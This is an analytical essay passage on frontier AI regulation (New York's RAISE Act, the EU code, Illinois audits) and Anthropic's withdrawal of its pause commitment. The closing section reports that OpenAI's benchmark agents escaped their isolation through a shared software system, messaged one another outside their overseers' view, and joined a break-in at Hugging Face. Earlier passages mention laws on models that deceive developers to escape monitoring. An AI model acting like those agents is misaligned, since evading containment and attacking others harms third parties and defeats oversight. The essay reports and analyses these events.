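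The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order that might have forced a company to withdraw a dangerous model. This power was more important than the fines, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and that the sponsors had wanted stronger restrictions. MultiState's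 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the compromise replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law but kept several important provisions of the original.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the earlier article in full. Its replacement omits the ban on risky deployment, the duty to install safeguards and the power to seek an injunction. It also lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

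Under the final law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer can meet this requirement even if its model has failed every safety test.

The complaint about specificity was reasonable, since "unreasonable risk" is open to dispute. If-then commitments were supposed to supply the missing detail. But by December 2025 even Anthropic could not say whether its models had reached its own biology threshold, so New York had no well-tested trigger to adopt. The state removed the ban, though it could have kept it and asked a regulator to define the standard over time.

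Even the original RAISE Act might not have stopped the release of a model whose danger was uncertain. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the release created an unreasonable risk, and a laboratory trial in which novices did no better with AI would have helped the defence. The original text would have mattered most for a clearly dangerous model or a company that had made no serious attempt at safeguards.

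### A halt that developers define for themselves

The EU's code comes closest to making an if-then commitment part of a regulatory system. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission over nine months. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding obligations. The Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

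A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and explain why this system keeps the overall risk acceptable. It may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will, it must take measures such as withholding or recalling the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

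Under the EU text, a signatory that judges its risks unacceptable must stop development and release until they are acceptable. Karnofsky therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring pauses under certain circumstances.

But the developer writes the criteria for that judgement. The code limits this freedom by requiring a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users bypass. The developer's framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art". In a borderline case, a developer could still decide that its margin was wide enough, and the regulator would have to challenge its reasoning.

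Before a signatory sells a model, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report has to include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The public may see much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

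The code also deals with the sceptic who signs a commitment but does not prepare to meet it. It requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and to state its assumptions. A developer may still forecast that the next tier is decades away, but the AI Office could compare that forecast with competitors' forecasts.

Its security requirements are much more specific than anything in the American laws. A signatory must protect its systems against attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The listed measures include a registry of every device that holds the model's weights, strong encryption, background checks for people with access, and barriers to stop a model from copying itself out. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose.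 These requirements resemble the protection against non-state attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3, so in this case a safeguard from a voluntary policy has a detailed counterpart in a regulatory text.

The code's success depends on the AI Office having enough people to check these documents. In a statement published with the final text, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. They wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and warned that nobody there was responsible for studying frontier developments and working out what they meant for the office. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according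 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Audits and reports of harm

Illinois added a requirement for independent audits, which California and New York had left out. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have a third party audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As in New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

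Such audits could find problems that companies miss or do not report. An auditor who checked whether the framework's safeguards were running might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier sooner. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its duties, which include following a framework that the company wrote. A company can therefore pass even if its framework sets a weak threshold.

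For outside scrutiny, the EU instead has independent evaluators test the model itself. A signatory may skip this step if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception may matter a good deal.

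All the laws require companies to report serious incidents, and the deadlines have become shorter since California's SB 53, which allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Illinois has the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

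Because if-then commitments are meant to prevent disasters, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California's law and New York's final law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a terrorist group stole the weights of a dangerous model, these provisions would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. New York's original text would have covered such a theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The EU code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and lists the theft of weights as an example.

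California and New York require one kind of report before anyone is harmed. If a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, the developer must tell the state, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is close to the kind of warning sign that early commitments were meant to detect. The state must review the report, but neither law requires the developer to stop using the model in the meantime.

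### Did the template work?

Anthropic counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code among the successes of its responsible scaling policy (RSP). Its February 2026 announcement noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that governments had begun to require them. Anthropic wrote that encouraging this kind of rigorous transparency was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". The company meets the new requirements partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has a different purpose from its voluntary policy.

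In the same announcement, Anthropic was much less positive about government in general. It said that action on AI safety had been slow, that policymakers had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that safety had not yet gained meaningful support at the federal level. Anthropic had hoped that models reaching its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but this had mostly not happened.

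Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, thought that much of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing consisted of requirements to have something like an RSP, and that governments had not gone on to require specific, ambitious safeguards. He concluded that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has yet done. In the policy discussions he had seen, officials cared enormously about whether developers could adopt a safety practice without unduly slowing the industry.

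The American laws fit this explanation well, since California and New York wrote into law the parts of the frameworks that companies were already carrying out. The 2024 commitments complicate it slightly. The leading companies had all promised to stop in some circumstances, so legislators could have copied a halt from the same documents that gave them thresholds and risk assessments. But companies had several years of practice in writing frameworks and testing models, and little or none in holding back a leading model because its safeguards were late.

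If Karnofsky is right, leading by example has a limit that its defenders did not emphasize in 2023. He now hopes companies will adopt more safety measures that do not slow them down, so that governments can gradually require those measures of everyone. This could spread better filters, security and risk reports, but it offers no obvious route to a mandatory delay, which slows a company by definition. A company would have to delay first, to its own disadvantage, or a government would have to require delay without an example to follow.

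He gives too little weight to how close two states came to a ban. The legislatures of California and New York both voted to forbid releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but each governor blocked the ban. Most legislators in two large states were therefore willing to go beyond current practice. Industry pressure and the governors' objections explain the outcome at least as well as a general reluctance to require anything new.

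This record is also relevant to the dispute between Campos and Hubinger. Campos feared in 2023 that companies would promote a weak version of RSPs and that policymakers would accept it in place of something stronger. Under pressure from the industry, New York replaced a ban on dangerous deployments with a duty to publish and follow a framework. But Hochul's stated reason was vagueness, and nobody can show that the original text would have survived without company frameworks. The bills with bans came after the first RSPs, which suggests that RSPs did not stop legislators from asking for more.

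Hubinger expected that small measures would lead to larger ones, and some did. New York shortened California's deadline for incident reports and let its regulator consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new law. Illinois added audits. By 2026 Amodei was also proposing federal legislation. So far the additions to state law only give governments more information and better ways to check it, and none would make a developer wait.

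A sceptic might reasonably be content with this result. Bommasani and colleagues had argued for gathering evidence before adopting highly committal rules, and the new laws will produce a good deal of it. Someone who accepted if-then commitments in place of a pause has less reason to be content, because American law left out the delay, which was the part of the commitment that resembled a pause.

### A conditional treaty

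In a late 2024 article for *TIME*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed applying the same idea to countries through a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

The group thought many people would reject an immediate global pause, partly because the most dangerous systems might be a long way off and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. But it also thought that another breakthrough as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might allow somebody to build human-level AI with only a few months of training. It concluded that a treaty had to be in place before then. The argument draws heavily on Bengio and colleagues' proposal for if-then commitments, which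 the group cited.

The group proposed that government AI safety institutes decide when AI was too close to a dangerous level, because the institutes already knew how to test models and were independent of the companies. Narrow systems for tasks such as climate modelling or finding medicines could continue. So could more general systems, if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which the group described as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors.

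A limit of one loss of control in 50,000 years would make the treaty far stricter than it first appears. A developer would have to show that the yearly risk was no more than 0.002 percent, while people in the 2023 debate had put the risk of catastrophe at anywhere from 1 to 90 percent. Nobody could have justified a figure with three decimal places. Even METR's reviewers, who thought the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, could not confidently rule out misalignment. Once the institutes declared that AI was too close to a loss of control, the exception for safe general models would probably have been unusable, and the treaty would have worked as an open-ended pause.

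Readers questioned whether it would ever reach that point, and one asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope that everyone could stop there. The question applies to every if-then commitment, because waiting for evidence of danger means getting closer to it. It is particularly hard for a treaty, because the institutes would have to recognize the danger from tests that have given unclear results even for biology. Two rival governments would then have to accept the finding when they expected the greatest advantage from their most advanced models.

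A treaty has an important advantage over a company's promise, because a country that stops under a treaty can expect its main rival to stop too. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to its competitors. The treaty only helps, though, if each country can check that the other has stopped. The group argued that verification would be in the signatories' own interest, and a reader asked how they would do it. That interest might persuade governments to look for a method, but they would need to find one before relying on the treaty.

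Another reader objected to the article's political optimism. The article had named Donald Trump, then president-elect, and people close to him as aware of the danger. The reader thought that Trump and his daughter Ivanka had taken their views largely from an argument that the United States should build human-level AI before China, which is close to the opposite of agreeing to stop together. A defender of the proposal replied that people often start to worry about advanced AI only after they realize how powerful it could be. That may be true of some leaders, but the same realization can also persuade them to race to build it.

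An early pause aims to stop development well before it becomes dangerous, but its supporters have to win agreement before there is convincing evidence of danger. The conditional treaty would let governments sign before debating the evidence. The United States would probably also need a new domestic law to comply with the treaty, since neither California's law nor New York's lets officials order a developer to stop training.

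## February 2026: Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

In early 2026, no American law required a developer to stop if its safeguards were not ready in time, so Anthropic's promise to do so was voluntary. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February. Version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) contains no general commitment to pause, although the company kept some of its other obligations and added new ones.

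### The wording before and after

In 2023 Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. During a pause, its partners would keep access to the models they already had. Anthropic added in a footnote that even if other companies' models could pose a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

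Anthropic loosened the details over the next two years. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it added a clause allowing it to weaken its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define each safety level before its models reached the one below. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said that terrorists were more likely to get help by bypassing the public product's safeguards than by stealing weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This explanation is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

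Even so, the central promise remained. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends that every leading developer do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. They refer to security level 4 (SL4), defined by the research organization RAND, which is meant to protect model weights from theft by states.

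| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for expert teams in making new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 security |
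| AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not commit such sabotage |
| Automation of AI research and other sensitive research | Pursue security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test models' behaviour, seek outside review | A strong argument covering attacks by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

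The two lists are nearly the same for the first danger, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ most for the last, where Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

Anthropic also keeps several procedural duties. It must have an official responsible for the policy, let staff report violations anonymously, and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. It may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns. The board can change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. In GovAI's assessment of version 3.0, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

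### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Two promises to delay remain. Both depend on competitors and cover "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 roughly means models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

One applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at reasonable cost, but it does not promise to wait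 until it has done so.

Anthropic would have no obligation to delay in the situation that worried people most in 2023, a close race in which some companies are careless. Even in the two situations its promises cover, Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models, and it concedes that it often will not. Karnofsky regards these promises mainly as a signal of the company's intentions.

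GovAI points out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and must raise them only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to make up for some of what it removed. One is the Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its public models and from any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must also explain in each report whether the benefits justify the risks and why it chose to go ahead.

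If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, but continues partly because its own models add little to that risk, the report must also cover its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve. Under the old policy, the company was supposed to stop if it found the risk unacceptable, but now it must explain why it is continuing.

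Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a safety researcher to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. It was running pilot reviews in February, before any of its models required one.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its progress openly. The goals include unconventional research into information security and a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed laws that become stricter as the risk grows.

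By April Anthropic had met two of the goals, but one of these was only to launch the security projects. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters, and for that method to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so this is some evidence that a company will do difficult safety work without committing to pause if it fails, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

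### Changes up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought this was appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the two promises do not cover. That version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

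A company is always free to pause, so these changes express an intention but don't specify what would trigger a pause. Another April revision has more force because it lets the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also kept rewriting the threshold for automated AI research. This affects pausing because the remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

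Doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling a year's growth, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. A year at double speed would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July the company added that AI might dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed research enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is defensible, but it means AI could do a large part of the company's research before either promise to delay applied.

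### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, which it thought together made the old policy unworkable. First, its models had approached some thresholds, such as the one for biological weapons, without clearly crossing them. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation, so such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade governments to restrain all developers. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels.

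Anthropic illustrated the last problem with a RAND report on protecting model weights. The report's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. RAND found that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for security roughly at SL4, which GovAI equates with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard. RAND's finding about SL5 therefore does not show that the next step up was impossible. Karnofsky offers better support for that claim. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He also wrote that he knew of no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's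 work so severely that the effect would be similar.

A promise to wait for safeguards is meant for cases where they are not ready. METR said in 2023 that some safeguards might require major scientific advances and an indefinite halt. The difficulty of developing them makes the promise harder to keep, but it is a reason to abandon the promise only if stopping while other developers continue would do more harm than good.

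Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Looser definitions would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than an openly withdrawn promise.

### Whether stopping alone makes the world safer

Anthropic describes its difficulty as a collective action problem, in which a step that would help if everyone took it may fail or backfire if one party takes it alone. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models or influence the industry. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

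Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone, and denied that the company was making a U-turn. But Anthropic plainly reversed its position on one point, because it said in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, and it now treats their conduct as a reason to go ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three developers has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 percent. For the pause to make the world less safe, it would have to raise the risk from each of the other two from 5 percent to more than 7.4 percent. That might happen if they lost the benefit of the careful company's research or felt less pressure to match its safeguards.

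That is possible, but Anthropic did not try to estimate it. The answer probably depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so if two are already on sale, keeping a third off the market achieves little. But every developer that might lose control of its model adds a separate chance of disaster. The argument for continuing is therefore weaker for misaligned AI, the danger that most worried many early supporters of these policies.

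The new policy is also weaker for whichever company reaches a threshold first. Under the clause added in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, so its own contribution to the risk would be small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is now willing to cross a threshold first, even when its contribution isn't small. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead answers this objection only if the lead is clear.

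### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change the following month and takes significant responsibility for it. He thought the old policy had design flaws and was pleased to replace it. He did not present the change as a reluctant response to recent political disappointments.

By his account, he wanted the policies in 2023 to give companies a strong reason to build safeguards quickly, to test practices that governments might later require, and to help people agree on how dangerous AI models were becoming. He says a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but his goals did not depend on this. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer commitment.

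This is a credible description of his own aims. METR's original proposal had an exception for reckless competitors, and Mowshowitz quotes a critic of Anthropic who recalls that Karnofsky had always described a weaker commitment than the company's employees did. But Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it wrote the policy, and his intentions do not determine what the company had promised. Anthropic itself had described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

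Karnofsky's strongest argument is that the old rules discouraged honest assessments inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track to be good enough, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

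An announcement from two weeks before the rewrite shows how easily such pressure could have influenced Anthropic's judgements. On 10 February the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. To its credit, it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. But crossing the next threshold could have required a halt, and the company would have made that judgement with similarly uncertain tests and much more to lose.

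The new system reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Anthropic can report a high risk without having to shut down its work, but a company that called its own models dangerous could still expect alarmed customers, bad publicity and attention from regulators.

### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky also concluded that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Preventing models from helping with chemical and biological weapons was hard but possible. The ASL-3 security target was less useful because people disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met even without its most elaborate new controls.

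He worried that the policy had drawn too much effort into those controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's network, and too little into duller work on Anthropic's general security. The requirements for later levels were so daunting that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the thresholds were far away. He compared this to a five-kilometre run, in which a runner will go faster by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

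The comparison leaves out the purpose of the targets. A runner who sets a personal record has succeeded, but a company can meet every goal on its Roadmap and still have a model that is too dangerous to use. The old policy based its safeguards on what would make a model safe, while the Roadmap's goals are based on what the company can manage. Karnofsky acknowledges this gap and does not believe that voluntary policies of either kind can keep the risk low. He wanted the industry recommendations to state separately what would do so.

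He had considered whether a pause might alarm governments into acting. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded while encouraging its competitors and helping them raise money and recruit. He also thought the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. A solo pause might still be right in some future situation, but he had very little confidence that anyone could define that situation in advance.

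Some readers asked why Anthropic had not waited until a threshold forced the decision. He replied that the old rules were distorting Anthropic's work every day, and that a retreat at the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies. The second point is persuasive, because if Anthropic had dropped the promise only when it required a pause, nobody could have told whether the company had carefully reconsidered or was making an excuse.

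### People who had relied on the promise

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but he still considered the promise broken. People had relied on it, and he thought a company should face consequences for breaking such a promise even if doing so was the right decision.

He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka agreed with dropping the old policy because he thought it was obviously unworkable and should never have been published, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for making the promise.

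Mowshowitz also reprints an exchange from the 2023 debate. A critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would actually pause, and Hubinger answered that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the original policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words alone, but they were a misleading answer to someone asking what the company would actually do.

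Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked whether Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism.

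Thomas disagreed about regulation. He thought the voluntary experiment had been useful partly because it showed that precise thresholds set years ahead worked badly. If legislators had written them into law first, the rules might have caused a backlash. This is a reasonable defence of trying commitments out, but it does not help people who supported the policies because they expected a halt. Mowshowitz says that many had accepted the policies as a compromise under which scaling could continue for now but would stop if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic benefited from their acceptance for more than two years. It built the ASL-3 safeguards in that time, but it withdrew the promise to stop before it had to act on it.

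Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public reports and goals but was concerned about losing a clear trigger. He told *TIME* that the danger might now rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a serious cost to itself. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Whether this meets his test depends on how long the pause lasts and how much it costs Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as still calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

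### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the promise had made such a release more damaging to the company's reputation. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They did not expect people to react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic found the danger unacceptable but justified going ahead anyway.

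However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they saw only three choices. The company could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but invoke its exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the third choice because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

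Both parts of this verdict can be right. A promise that a company would break under extreme pressure might still restrain it in less extreme cases, such as by making it wait a few weeks for a late safeguard. Anthropic gave up that weaker restraint too. It could have kept some restraint by promising, for example, to delay for a limited time regardless of what its rivals did.

Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic was doing less than this reasoning required. They regretted that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework".

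### What other developers promise

GovAI counted eleven other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it. It feared that some would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, let the company choose between pausing work and taking other steps.

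OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same pressure that Anthropic described. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without action from regulators. Karnofsky predicted that such a policy would not make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, OpenAI's firmer wording offers little more protection than Google DeepMind's looser wording. Anthropic's retreat is a reason not to rely on a promise to halt that a company can revise by itself, though it does not show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would break its word.

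### A promise by one company and a rule for all of them

Anthropic removed the commitment before its policy had clearly required a long pause, so the effects of such a pause on the company, its competitors and government policy remain unknown. The episode shows that a developer unusually willing to make this promise would not stay bound by it while its rivals were not bound. That is strong evidence against relying on one company to stop alone.

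The removal is much weaker evidence against a conditional halt that binds every leading developer, because no government has tried one. Anthropic recommends something close to this. In version 3.0, it says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with different countries using similar standards of evidence. Karnofsky compares this to how the United States regulates drugs.

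Such a rule would remove the main objection to stopping, since a developer that waited would not lose its lead to a competitor under the same rule. It might also make the safeguards easier to build. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers need to protect their weights only from attackers outside the common regime, because those inside it would no longer threaten one another's models. If the countries with the most capable hackers joined, developers could need considerably less security.

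Ambiguous tests would still be a problem. A developer facing a compulsory halt would have at least as much reason as Anthropic had to deny that its model had crossed a threshold, so someone else with access to the company's models and data would have to make that judgement. Even then, the answer might be unclear, as METR found in its November 2026 review.

Companies are unlikely to all pause merely by copying Anthropic's new conditions. Suppose several developers are in a close race, and each promises to adopt strong safeguards once it has evidence that all the others have done so. If none has strong safeguards at the start, none has to act, and all can keep their promises while continuing to build more dangerous models. A government could solve this problem by requiring all of them to adopt the safeguards at the same time.

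## June to December 2026: serious incidents and proposals to slow AI

Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause partly because it thought unclear test results would not persuade governments to restrain every developer. A much clearer warning came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in showed directly what the agents could do, so nobody had to infer it from a score. The following months are therefore a better test of the 2023 bet than the biology results were.

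### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

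OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents found that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the system as a message board. These agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

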